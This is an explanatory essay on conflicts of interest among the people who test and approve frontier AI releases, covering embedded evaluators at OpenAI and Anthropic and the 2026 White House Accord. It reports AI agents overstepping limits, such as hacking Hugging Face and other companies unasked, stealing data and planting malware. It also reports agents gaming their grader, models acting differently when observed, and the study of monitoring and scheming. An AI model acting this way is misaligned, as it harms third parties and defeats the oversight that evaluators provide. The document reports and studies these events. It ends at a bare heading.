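# Conflicts of interest among reviewers of frontier AI releases

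## Who approves a frontier release and what counts as a tie

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day, such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Before a developer releases such a model to the public or widens access to it, people inside and outside the company test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping with hacking or biological weapons, and for unintended behaviour. Their findings inform the decision to release. Some of these reviewers have a conflict of interest because they stand to gain or lose from that decision. They draw a salary from the developer, hold its shares, or depend on it for their next contract.

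A reviewer with a conflict of interest would ordinarily withdraw and be replaced by a qualified person without one, but for frontier models it is not clear that such a person is available. One response is to exclude tied reviewers anyway and give their approval no weight. Another is to follow the legal rule that lets a conflicted judge hear a case when no other judge can. A third is to grade the ties, bar reviewers with the worst ones, and attach conditions to the rest. All three depend on knowing who approves a release, and most people who review a model don't make that decision.

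### From the last tests to launch

Release processes vary between developers, but they begin with an internal safety team. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, describes two stages. The team first tests whether the model crosses a capability threshold, a level of ability that the developer treats as a sign of severe risk, such as being able to give substantial help in making a biological weapon. If it does, the developer adds safeguards and the team tests those too. Someone then has to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, which is a separate job from supplying the evidence.

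Where the developer has an internal review group, its members read the results and advise. They are also employees, often more senior ones, and may recommend a delay or further safeguards, but their recommendation is binding only if the company's own rules make it so. An executive normally approves the release. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes the same sequence, in which the developer decides whether to release the model after rounds of testing and fixing.

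Executives can ignore the advice. The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems (cited in Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Executives can also withhold a model. OpenAI decided not to release its next Astra model after the new agent failed to stay within the scope of its tasks (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*).

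The board of directors sits above the executives and can in principle stop a launch, since it can overrule or dismiss a chief executive. A committee of the board has only the powers the board gives it. In the White House Accord of September 2026, six companies agreed that each should have an independent committee to "oversee and receive reports from the teams operating the controls", as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. The committee should also make sure that any problems get fixed, but the accord's wording there doesn't give it a vote on particular releases.

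Developers invite outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum lists three things these evaluators may do: check the developer's own tests by rerunning them or reviewing the method, test the model with their own methods, or provide expertise and extra labor. Providing labor is closer to temporary staffing than to review, so an outsider named in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, may have reviewed the model or only helped the developer test it. The Forum says outside work always complements the company's internal processes rather than replacing them.

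SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days with Astra before the public release but got four, NPR reported. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluation organisations have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs 20 business days or more. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. An evaluator with the power to approve the release could have delayed the launch until the test was finished. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the nonprofit AI Futures Project, said the reason is that the companies "have all the bargaining power".

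Government institutes have more standing but, so far, not much more formal power. Britain's AI Security Institute tests models before launch with the companies' cooperation. Its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before February 2025, said the science was too young for such tests to certify that a system is safe. In the United States, President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up government review of frontier models before release, but the scheme is voluntary (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*; Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord*, 2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has called for an agency that could block or pull a dangerous model, much as the Federal Aviation Administration inspects aircraft before they fly (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads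 like a Cold War playbook*). His proposal implies that no American agency has that power yet.

So the phrase "approved by independent evaluators" is usually inaccurate. The evaluators supply results, and an executive with a very large stake in the launch approves the release. Outsiders' ties still matter, because when a developer cites an outside test in a system card, readers may well take it as assurance that the model is safe, whatever the evaluator meant.

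### Kinds of tie

A tie is any relationship that gives a reviewer a stake in the developer's goodwill or success. Financial ties are the most obvious kind, but a tie can form without any payment.

| Tie | Example |
|---|---|
| Salary | A safety engineer whose manager also answers for the launch date |
| Equity | A director or employee with shares in a developer that plans to list on the stock market |
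| Fees | An audit firm that the developer pays and can decline to rehire |
| Other business | Accenture, which has embedded evaluators at Anthropic and also promotes Anthropic's tools to businesses |
| Free access and computing credits | METR, a nonprofit evaluator that uses companies' models without paying for all the computing power |
| Past or hoped-for employment | An evaluator who left the developer last year, or who would like to join it next year |
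| Personal relationships | A reviewer whose spouse or close friend helped to build the model |
| Rivalry | A reviewer who works for a competing developer |

Basu wrote, citing Reuters, that Anthropic's leaked prospectus for a stock market listing laid out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion. OpenAI was reportedly raising money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A long-serving employee with equity in either company may care much more about how a delayed launch affects the share price than about next month's pay. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the company would put off its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". This at least partly concedes that a listing can conflict with a careful release.

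Free access is the least visible of these ties because no invoice records it. An evaluator can get unreleased models only from their developer, which can stop inviting it to test them. METR has disclosed that this arrangement gives it a reason to stay on good terms with developers, and said it takes no other compensation from AI companies.

Unlike the other ties, rivalry biases a reviewer *against* the developer. The direction of a reviewer's bias affects how informative an approval or an objection is. Suppose (the figures are invented) that an employee would approve 98% of safe models and 60% of unsafe ones, while a reviewer without ties would approve 90% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones. The employee's approval is then only about 1.6 times as likely for a safe model as for an unsafe one (0.98 / 0.60), compared with 4.5 times for the untied reviewer's (0.90 / 0.20). But the employee's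 objection is 20 times as likely for an unsafe model as for a safe one (0.40 / 0.02), compared with 8 times for the untied reviewer's (0.80 / 0.10). An employee's objection therefore deserves a very careful hearing because it goes against her own interest, and a rival's approval does for the same reason.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

Financial auditors have long distinguished two kinds of independence. A reviewer is independent *in fact* when no tie influences her judgement, and independent *in appearance* when a reasonable outsider who knew all her ties would see no reason to doubt her impartiality. The AI Security Institute had a similar distinction in mind when it wrote of removing "real or perceived conflicts or biases".

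A reviewer can be independent in fact without appearing so, or appear independent without being so. A salaried engineer who would block a launch over one bad test result, even if it lost her the bonus, is independent in fact, but outsiders cannot know that. An academic with no declared tie looks independent but may be hoping for a job offer from the company whose model he is testing. For the purposes of recusal and disclosure, a reviewer is conflicted if she fails the test of appearance, so calling her conflicted does not accuse her of anything.

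The test gives weight to appearance because outsiders cannot see whether a reviewer's judgement is honest, and often the reviewer can't either. A workable rule therefore has to rest on the contracts, shareholdings and job histories that outsiders can inspect. Such a rule will sometimes exclude an honest expert, which could be a serious loss in a field with few experts. The observer in the test also has to be informed, or any rumour would be enough to disqualify a reviewer.

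The British institute's essay says third-party evaluators have legitimacy that often comes from their "independence and absence of conflicts of interest". Given what NPR has since reported about Accenture and METR, readers cannot assume that a third-party evaluator has no conflicts. They can learn from the label who employs the evaluator, but little about the evaluator's other ties to the developer.

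### What makes an approval good

People who argue over whether a release had a proper sign-off are often arguing about different things. One is whether the approval was *correct*, meaning that the model was safe enough to release. An approval can be incorrect even if no harm follows, because a model with a one-in-ten chance of causing a disaster was not safe enough to release.

An approval can also be good because the reviewers reached it by a *fair procedure*. This means they were competent, had enough time and access, considered the objections, and did not judge their own work or investments. Finally, an approval can be good because the people who bear the risk have *reason to accept* it. Most of those people are not customers. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers and had not asked for the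 agents to have any access. Having reason to accept a decision is different from accepting it, since the public can trust a worthless certificate or reject a sound one.

A review can easily be correct, fair or open without being all three. A reviewer with valuable stock options may approve a model that is in fact harmless, which makes the approval correct but the procedure bad. A panel with no conflicts of interest may approve a model that becomes dangerous a month later. A panel could also be both right and fair but work entirely in secret, leaving the people exposed to the risk with nothing they could rely on.

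If correctness were easy to check, the other two would matter less, because one could simply look at whether the reviewers got it right. With AI models one mostly can't, at least not on the day of release. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is very hard to make test results say much beyond the particular settings of the test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, has warned that models increasingly notice when they are under observation, so that the ability to evaluate them unobserved is slipping away. (Mallen does think that there is strong evidence that current models are not pursuing very long-term goals of their own, so the tests are far from useless.)

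This uncertainty can support opposite conclusions. One is that if nobody can verify the answer, people can rely only on the procedure, which a conflicted reviewer compromises. The other is that the people who know the model best, most of whom work for the developer, have the best chance of answering such a hard question correctly. The dispute over necessity is largely about which argument should prevail.

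### Why the question became pressing in autumn 2026

That summer a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and other targets without being asked to, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Anthropic's chief executive acknowledged that his company had similar but less severe incidents.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, responded on 12 September with a plan to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He committed Anthropic, immediately and unilaterally, to the first step, which was to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". These embedded evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of models and of the training that produces them (alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developers intend). Amodei wanted them because, although Anthropic already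 publishes hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singled out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*.

Under Amodei's plan, embedded evaluators would verify, report and help assess. They would see far more than ordinary evaluators but would still not approve anything. Amodei cites the supervisors who sit inside banks as a precedent, but the comparison only partly fits, because a bank supervisor answers to a public authority with legal powers. Amodei also competes with the company whose failure is his main example, though he warns against treating the failure as that company's problem alone.

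Altman replied that he agreed about pacing and that OpenAI would also adopt independent evaluators with employee-like access, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. On 16 November, OpenAI signed narrower agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which get access to "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo's team of six will work inside the company for four months. It may publish unfavourable findings, but OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material, and Apollo cannot use what employees tell it unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but argued that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge. That seems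 right on the published terms, because the evaluators get only selected resources rather than an employee's access, and Apollo's four-month term is not "ongoing". OpenAI does call this a first phase, with further embedded work to come.

Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, after the pledges and before these agreements. It sets out four layers of control: internal monitoring of models, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside assessment, and the board committee. For the outside assessment, each company is to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator to carry out independent assessments" of whether its controls, monitoring and detection work as intended.

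The clause uses the word "independent" twice without defining it. It also doesn't specify which ties would disqualify an auditor, who chooses and pays the auditor, or what happens if the auditor is dissatisfied. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* adds that the signatories set no technical standards for what an auditor must test, named no auditors, and provided for no supervising agency or penalties. The auditor examines whether a company's controls work, but a company could pass and still release a model that it should not have.

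It is debatable how firmly the signatories bound themselves even to this much. A former negotiator of national security agreements, writing in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, objects to the wording that the companies "believe" each of them "should" adopt the four layers, because a government lawyer would strike those words from a contract. The objection is fair, although the same page also states that the companies "are committed to doing this", and nobody outside the companies can enforce the agreement either way.

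The Accord has also created a market for auditors, which brings new interests. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, discussed who audits the AI auditors, under a headline about a "giant loophole" in the deal. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and Fortune stated this above her article.

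## The ties that today's reviewers have

A developer's own safety staff usually know its models better than any outsider, but they also have the closest tie to the developer, which pays them and can dismiss them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers disagree about the reason. The dispute also matters for outside reviewers, because Korbak had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated OpenAI's worst incident.

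### Employees who can lose their jobs

Wang, Balesni and Korbak, the three researchers OpenAI fired, all worked on safety or alignment, and two had helped to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The outside reviewers who examined OpenAI's internal records of the attack came from METR and Redwood Research. The three fired researchers had also voiced alarm publicly, in posts that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang had joined 1,385 other people in a petition asking the American government to pace AI development. Balesni had written, while still at OpenAI, that he thought AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. Korbak had written that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be free to say so.

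An OpenAI spokesperson told the Wall Street Journal that an investigation had confirmed that the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The newspaper's sources said the researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation. OpenAI added that the misconduct went further and that it had dismissed nobody for raising safety concerns. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that after the researchers published a letter to the company's safety leadership, OpenAI replied with an internal memo and a public statement. It agreed with the letter's recommendations, including continued work with outside researchers, but stood by the dismissals. It said the three had broken the company's trust, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety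 researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

Balesni says OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He wrote that he had never shared the company's intellectual property, called the reasons given for the dismissals a pretext, and invited OpenAI to write to the three researchers with any specific concerns. In their letter, the researchers also warned that the dismissals were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues.

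Outsiders can't tell who is right. OpenAI referred to a further breach of trust that the researchers had not mentioned, but thezvi points out that it did not claim to have told them what the breach was. He also reports that most people outside OpenAI who discussed the case believed the researchers, which is good evidence about OpenAI's reputation but only weak evidence about what happened. The two accounts could both be true. The researchers may have broken a rule on confidential information that OpenAI would have enforced less harshly against staff who had never criticised it.

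Whichever account is true, a safety employee at OpenAI now has a reason to hesitate before talking to an outside evaluator, particularly if she doesn't know what her three colleagues did wrong. Her objection to a release would still be strong evidence, but her silence is less reassuring than it was, because a penalty for objecting makes people keep quiet whether or not the model is safe.

In a lawsuit against OpenAI that ITPro reported in November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges more broadly that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety. If he is right, the pressure on safety staff existed long before October, but so far this is only one side's case in a new lawsuit.

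One of Balesni's fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, has not come true, at least in that form. In November the company chose METR as one of its four embedded assessors.

Executives can't simply dismiss directors, as they can staff. OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee, which Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab and another of the four assessors, will give the committee its complete, unredacted findings. It can also take disputes over access or redactions to the committee, directly if necessary. This is a useful check on the executives, who might otherwise decide what the board hears from an outside reviewer. But the committee is part of OpenAI's own governance, so "independent" can mean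 independent of the executives but not of the organisation. If OpenAI removes an alarming finding from the public version, the public depends on the committee to act on it.

### Accenture's business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture for its first embedded evaluation and announced the arrangement on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will lead the work, which includes evaluating Anthropic's models and red-teaming them (deliberately trying to make them misbehave). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in it over five years, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, and Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. Anthropic said it would do so because the work is important and urgent, but that in the long term the money should come from pooled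 or government sources. That comes close to conceding that direct payment is a poor arrangement, which Anthropic accepts for now because it is quick.

Accenture also promotes Anthropic's AI tools as part of its business with the company. When NPR asked about this work, Anthropic did not respond, and Accenture pointed to press releases in which the companies had not mentioned the potential conflict.

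If a Faculty evaluator found a fault serious enough to delay a model, her report would hurt a product that her colleagues elsewhere in Accenture are trying to sell, and it might damage relations with a client whose cooperation the whole programme needs. She would have reason to soften the report even if nobody told her to. Accenture's own investment may be a stronger tie than the fee, since the company can earn the money back only if Anthropic chooses to keep the programme going.

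On the other hand, Accenture is a very large company with many other clients, so losing Anthropic would probably not threaten its survival. A small evaluator that works with two or three developers might find it much harder to offend one of them. Accenture's reputation could also suffer if a model it examined goes badly wrong. How much these points reduce the conflict of interest depends on details such as whether Faculty's evaluators share managers or bonus targets with the people who sell Anthropic's tools. A company that wanted readers to trust the evaluation would presumably publish such details at the start.

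On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers signed a public letter asking for evaluators that have no other significant business with developers. Accenture would not meet that standard. Anthropic was also in talks with METR about METR joining parts of the embedded evaluation at its own expense.

### METR's funding and the dispute over its ties

The Straits Times reports that METR takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. METR says on its website that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it model access and tokens (the units of text developers use to measure how much a model is used).

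Whether METR works unpaid depends on the definition of pay. OpenAI wrote in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that some decline it. It counted both direct payment and subsidies for the cost of using its models as compensation. By that definition, the free tokens METR accepts are compensation. OpenAI also wrote that it never makes payment contingent on the results of an assessment. This rules out the most direct kind of pressure, but an assessor could still lose future invitations because of its results.

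METR needs the access more than the tokens. Its website lists 22 risk assessments and model evaluations up to September 2026, 19 of which METR labels as partnerships with a company. The other three are tests of Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone can download. So METR could keep testing models without any developer's goodwill, but it would mostly be testing them after their release, too late to inform the decision to release them.

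METR has also advised developers on their frontier safety policies, in which they set capability thresholds and promise safeguards, and it reviews developers' accounts of their own risks, including three of Anthropic's. This tie involves neither money nor access, but a reviewer who helped design a company's rules may be slow to notice their flaws.

David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, is among the critics who have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR responded by citing its funding policy, according to The Straits Times. Sacks's complaint could be true even if METR's statement is too, because someone who has invested in Anthropic need not be an executive of any AI company, and a friendship between two researchers involves no funding. NPR reports that METR also takes no payment from the companies' employees, but this still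 leaves out investors. METR could settle part of the dispute by listing any donors who hold a large stake in a developer.

It is also unclear which way such ties would bias METR. A person with a stake in Anthropic would gain from a lenient report on one of its Claude models and from a harsh report on an OpenAI model. If Sacks is right, his criticism applies to METR's work at both companies, and readers should correct for leniency toward Anthropic and harshness toward OpenAI.

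### The four assessors at OpenAI

The agreements that OpenAI announced on 16 November differ in length, access and purpose. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* has a part on conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, so the company at least recognises that its assessors can have conflicts. (A cooling-off period is the time that must pass between working for a developer and reviewing it, or the reverse.)

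The six evaluators from Apollo Research will investigate whether OpenAI's models try to undermine their own alignment or controls, or those of their successors. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this behavior, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether it could be detected from the models' reasoning. OpenAI will supply relevant code, data and training records. It may withhold information because of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property, but has agreed not to hide data merely because they make the company look bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report.

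OpenAI also selects the employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can suggest names. If an employee not on the list approaches an evaluator, the evaluator must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. So employees cannot raise a concern with Apollo in confidence, and after the October dismissals they may not want to do so openly.

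Apollo and OpenAI have previously worked together to stress-test OpenAI's training against scheming (a model's covert pursuit of its own aims). This gives Apollo expertise that few others have, but Apollo will now examine training methods that it has already studied with their developer. The record of that work is fairly encouraging, because it includes a result that is unflattering to OpenAI. In one joint project, they found that, as training goes on, models can increasingly favour whatever the grader of their work prefers over what the user asked for.

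Transluce has the shortest stated term, six weeks from early December. Its staff will work at OpenAI's offices and review the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception. They will get a handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts from earlier runs. OpenAI pays for the computing and provides devices and desks, but Transluce and its staff take no payment. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined, and how those refusals affected its conclusions. It says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

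OpenAI must also approve the Transluce staff who take part, and may screen them for conflicts of interest. OpenAI has a good reason to keep out someone with ties to a rival, who might pass on its secrets, but much less reason to keep out someone who hopes to work for OpenAI. Unless Transluce checks for such hopes itself, the screening could make the team friendlier to OpenAI.

METR's first assignment covers misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which the model learns from rewards for its actions. METR may set its own priorities within that run and will see monitoring records and saved versions of the model. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this is narrower than what METR had proposed. Mother Jones reported that METR had asked in October for access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee who studies similar questions.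 A second, broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring systems depends on the two agreeing on its scope, which they had not yet done. Transluce has a follow-up of about eight weeks planned for early 2027, and its details are also still open. Both will therefore be writing about OpenAI while negotiating the next round with it, which is probably the closest equivalent to a client's repeat business for an evaluator that takes no money.

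Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it works. Its staff will use the company's own platform to monitor training runs, debug undesired behaviour and improve alignment. Goodfire will share its findings mainly with OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish some of them. thezvi remarks that this looks a lot like contract work. It does look more like help with development than a review, since Goodfire will be improving the models it is supposed to assess.

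OpenAI has also considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that thezvi relays. Goodfire reportedly turned it down because it thought it could be more valuable in other ways. The refusal is some evidence of independence, because a company that wanted above all to please OpenAI could have sold itself. But Goodfire's owners now have a good idea of what OpenAI might pay, and they could change their minds. Reopening talks would be easier after a friendly assessment than after a hostile one.

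Apollo and Transluce have products too. Apollo advertises a monitoring tool called Watcher on its website, and Transluce offers Docent, a tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents. If OpenAI paid for either tool, the assessor would have a side business with OpenAI like the one Accenture has with Anthropic.

Several researchers consider the access too limited. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise of employee-like access "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to walk back quietly. Balesni wrote that in his last week at OpenAI he watched external auditors negotiate for small improvements in access, and asked his colleagues why such talks were necessary after Altman's promise.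 thezvi adds that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, although this was the main job Amodei had in mind for embedded evaluators.

Mother Jones objected that OpenAI approves the members of some teams, picks many of the interviewees, and sets different terms for each assessor. The magazine disclosed a tie of its own, which is that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI for copyright violations. Readers might discount its tone for that reason, but not these facts, most of which Transluce's and Apollo's own announcements confirm.

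OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said the assessors were getting deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Reuters has reported that AI companies also worry that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. That concern is reasonable and could justify having evaluators work on company devices and in supervised rooms. It is a weaker reason for OpenAI to choose the interviewees, because OpenAI can already request the redaction of any secret that comes up in an interview.

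### What reviewers may publish

Outside assessors sign non-disclosure agreements with OpenAI, which published excerpts from its contracts in November 2025. Under these terms, an assessor has to submit any publication to OpenAI and get written approval first. OpenAI describes the purpose as checking confidentiality and accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit approval to those two grounds. They also define the terms of the agreement itself as confidential. An assessor who wanted to tell readers about her tie to OpenAI, including who could veto her report, would therefore have needed OpenAI's permission. (The excerpts are only illustrative, and individual assessors may have negotiated better terms.)

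METR worked under similar conditions when it evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June. In a note on independence at the top of its post, METR (2026) disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text. Lawyers may need to check a post for trade secrets, but it is harder to see why communications staff, who manage the company's image, should have to approve a safety evaluation before it is published. METR deserves credit for disclosing this requirement, since readers could not otherwise have known about it.

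METR had better terms in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk from AI agents inside those companies. METR could state in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) that, except where it noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement takes little effort and is very useful, because readers can learn from it whether the missing passages would have changed the result.

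METR and Redwood Research could not offer that assurance after their pilot at OpenAI that summer. From 21 July to 11 August, each sent one researcher to examine the company's internal monitoring system, with access to code, documentation and some technical staff. OpenAI had someone accompany them on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that OpenAI received a 61-page report while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions. Both groups said they expected more transparency in future.

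The November agreements partly meet that expectation. Apollo calls its right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential. It plans two reports. If OpenAI declines to confirm something its employees have said, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to redactions, and will describe its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce has a minor tie to the forum, because its head of governance, Conrad Stosz, is the forum's chair.

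| Reviewer | Main ties | What the public knows of them | What the reviewer may publish | Role in the release decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety staff | Salary; OpenAI can dismiss them | The employment itself | Only what company policy on sensitive information allows | Supply evidence and advice |
| Accenture, at Anthropic | Direct funding; its own investment; promotes Anthropic's tools | The companies announced the funding; their press releases did not address the conflict | Unclear from news reports | Evaluates models; no reported power to approve |
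| METR | Free access and tokens; advice to developers; alleged ties to Anthropic's investors and staff | METR discloses the access and tokens | For GPT-5.6 Sol, only a text that OpenAI had approved | Supplies findings |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Access; earlier joint research | Apollo describes both | Two reports, subject to redaction, with an account of the limits | Supplies findings |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Free computing; a follow-up still under negotiation | Transluce published its terms | One report on released models only, subject to redaction | Supplies findings, in full to a board committee |
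| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; reported takeover approach | The Information reported the approach | Some findings as the work proceeds | Helps to monitor and debug training |

Under its agreement, Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so its report will cover only released models. This matters particularly for releases because if Transluce found a serious problem in an unreleased model during its six weeks, it could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but could not publish the result while OpenAI was still deciding whether to release the model. The assessors also currently have to take largely on trust how test results inform OpenAI's release decisions. OpenAI intends to give Transluce information about this in next year's follow-up.

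## The view that a tied reviewer's approval should not count

On the strictest view, a release is not approved until a reviewer without a disqualifying tie approves it. Employees, paid contractors and evaluators who have other business with the developer may still test the model, report what they find and object to the launch, and their objections may even deserve extra weight. But their approval does not count, no matter how many of them give it.

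### Why the public might reject a tied approval

The people who would suffer most from a bad decision usually have no part in choosing the reviewers. Freedman and Hadfield (2026), in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, describe how Anthropic went through its own records after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a testing environment to the internet. The models stole data from one company and planted malware at another, and nobody noticed at the time. This happened during testing rather than after a release, but the three companies, like anyone exposed to a released model, had not agreed to the risk or picked the people who judged it acceptable.

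When two companies go to arbitration, each normally has a say in choosing the arbitrator, and either can object to one who owns shares in the other. In an AI release, only the developer has a say in choosing the reviewer. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* notes that experts worry about evaluators' independence because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them.

This is a good argument for taking the choice away from developers, but it isn't enough by itself to rule out tied reviewers. If an elected government picked METR to review a model, the public would have chosen METR through its representatives, and METR would still have the same ties. To rule out METR, one would also have to show that its ties make its approval unreliable.

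The usual worry is that ties can bias honest reviewers. An evaluation involves many small judgements, such as how many attempts a model gets at a hacking task before the tester concludes that it can't do it, whether a partial success counts, and whether odd behaviour reveals a flaw in the model or in the test. The lenient choice is often defensible. A reviewer who hopes the developer will invite her back could make it every time, have a good reason every time, and sincerely believe that her ties played no part. We would therefore learn very little by asking her whether she feels biased.

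In *GPT-5.6 gets the Fable treatment*, Hashim (2026) extends the worry to people who don't work for a developer yet. He compares the stream of outside experts joining AI companies to the revolving door between regulators and industry, which can change a person's incentives too subtly for anyone to notice. An entry-level research economist at Anthropic earns nearly three times the median salary of an American professor of economics, politics or philosophy, and Hashim thinks access to the technology may tempt people even more than the money.

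Readers usually don't know that a reviewer has a tie or how much it affects that particular reviewer, so they can't correct for the bias. If they knew both, they could discount the approval as they would a reference from a friend, and no one would need to be excluded.

### How an approval can do more harm than no review

The argument from false reassurance is that an unreliable reviewer can do more harm than good. The reviewer will presumably stop at least some dangerous models, but other people may take fewer precautions because of the reviewer's approval.

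An example with invented figures shows how. Suppose ten unsafe models come up for review. A tied reviewer would approve six of them, and an untied reviewer would approve two. Developers release only the models that the reviewer approves. Businesses that connect a new model to their systems take precautions that prevent three quarters of the damage, but they drop these precautions once a reviewer approves the model.

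With no review at all, developers release all ten models, each does a quarter of its potential damage, and the total is 2.5 units. With the tied reviewer, developers release six models and each does its full damage, for a total of 6 units. She has stopped four dangerous models and the damage has still more than doubled. With the untied reviewer the total is 2 units, slightly better than no review. More generally, an approval that people trust increases the damage whenever the fraction of unsafe models that the reviewer lets through is larger than the fraction of damage that the precautions would have let through. (The example leaves out what precautions cost when the model is in fact safe. Sparing people that cost is a real benefit of an approval they can rely on.)

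How realistic this is depends on whether an approval makes anyone less careful. Most people who use a chatbot have never opened a system card, so an approval there can hardly change their behaviour. Businesses, insurers and officials are more likely to rely on one, and a law can require them to. According to the legislative digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early version of the California bill would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if a designated body had certified its model. A plaintiff would have had to rebut that presumption even if the body had close ties to the developer. The digest of the enacted law no longer mentions the presumption.

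Untied reviewers can also cause false reassurance, since UK AISI's doubts about certifying a model as safe apply whoever runs the tests. The METR and Redwood researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human's, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Removing every tie would not have given them more time. They disclosed these limits themselves, but someone who learned only that independent investigators had examined OpenAI would probably imagine something more thorough.

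### The letter of 18 September

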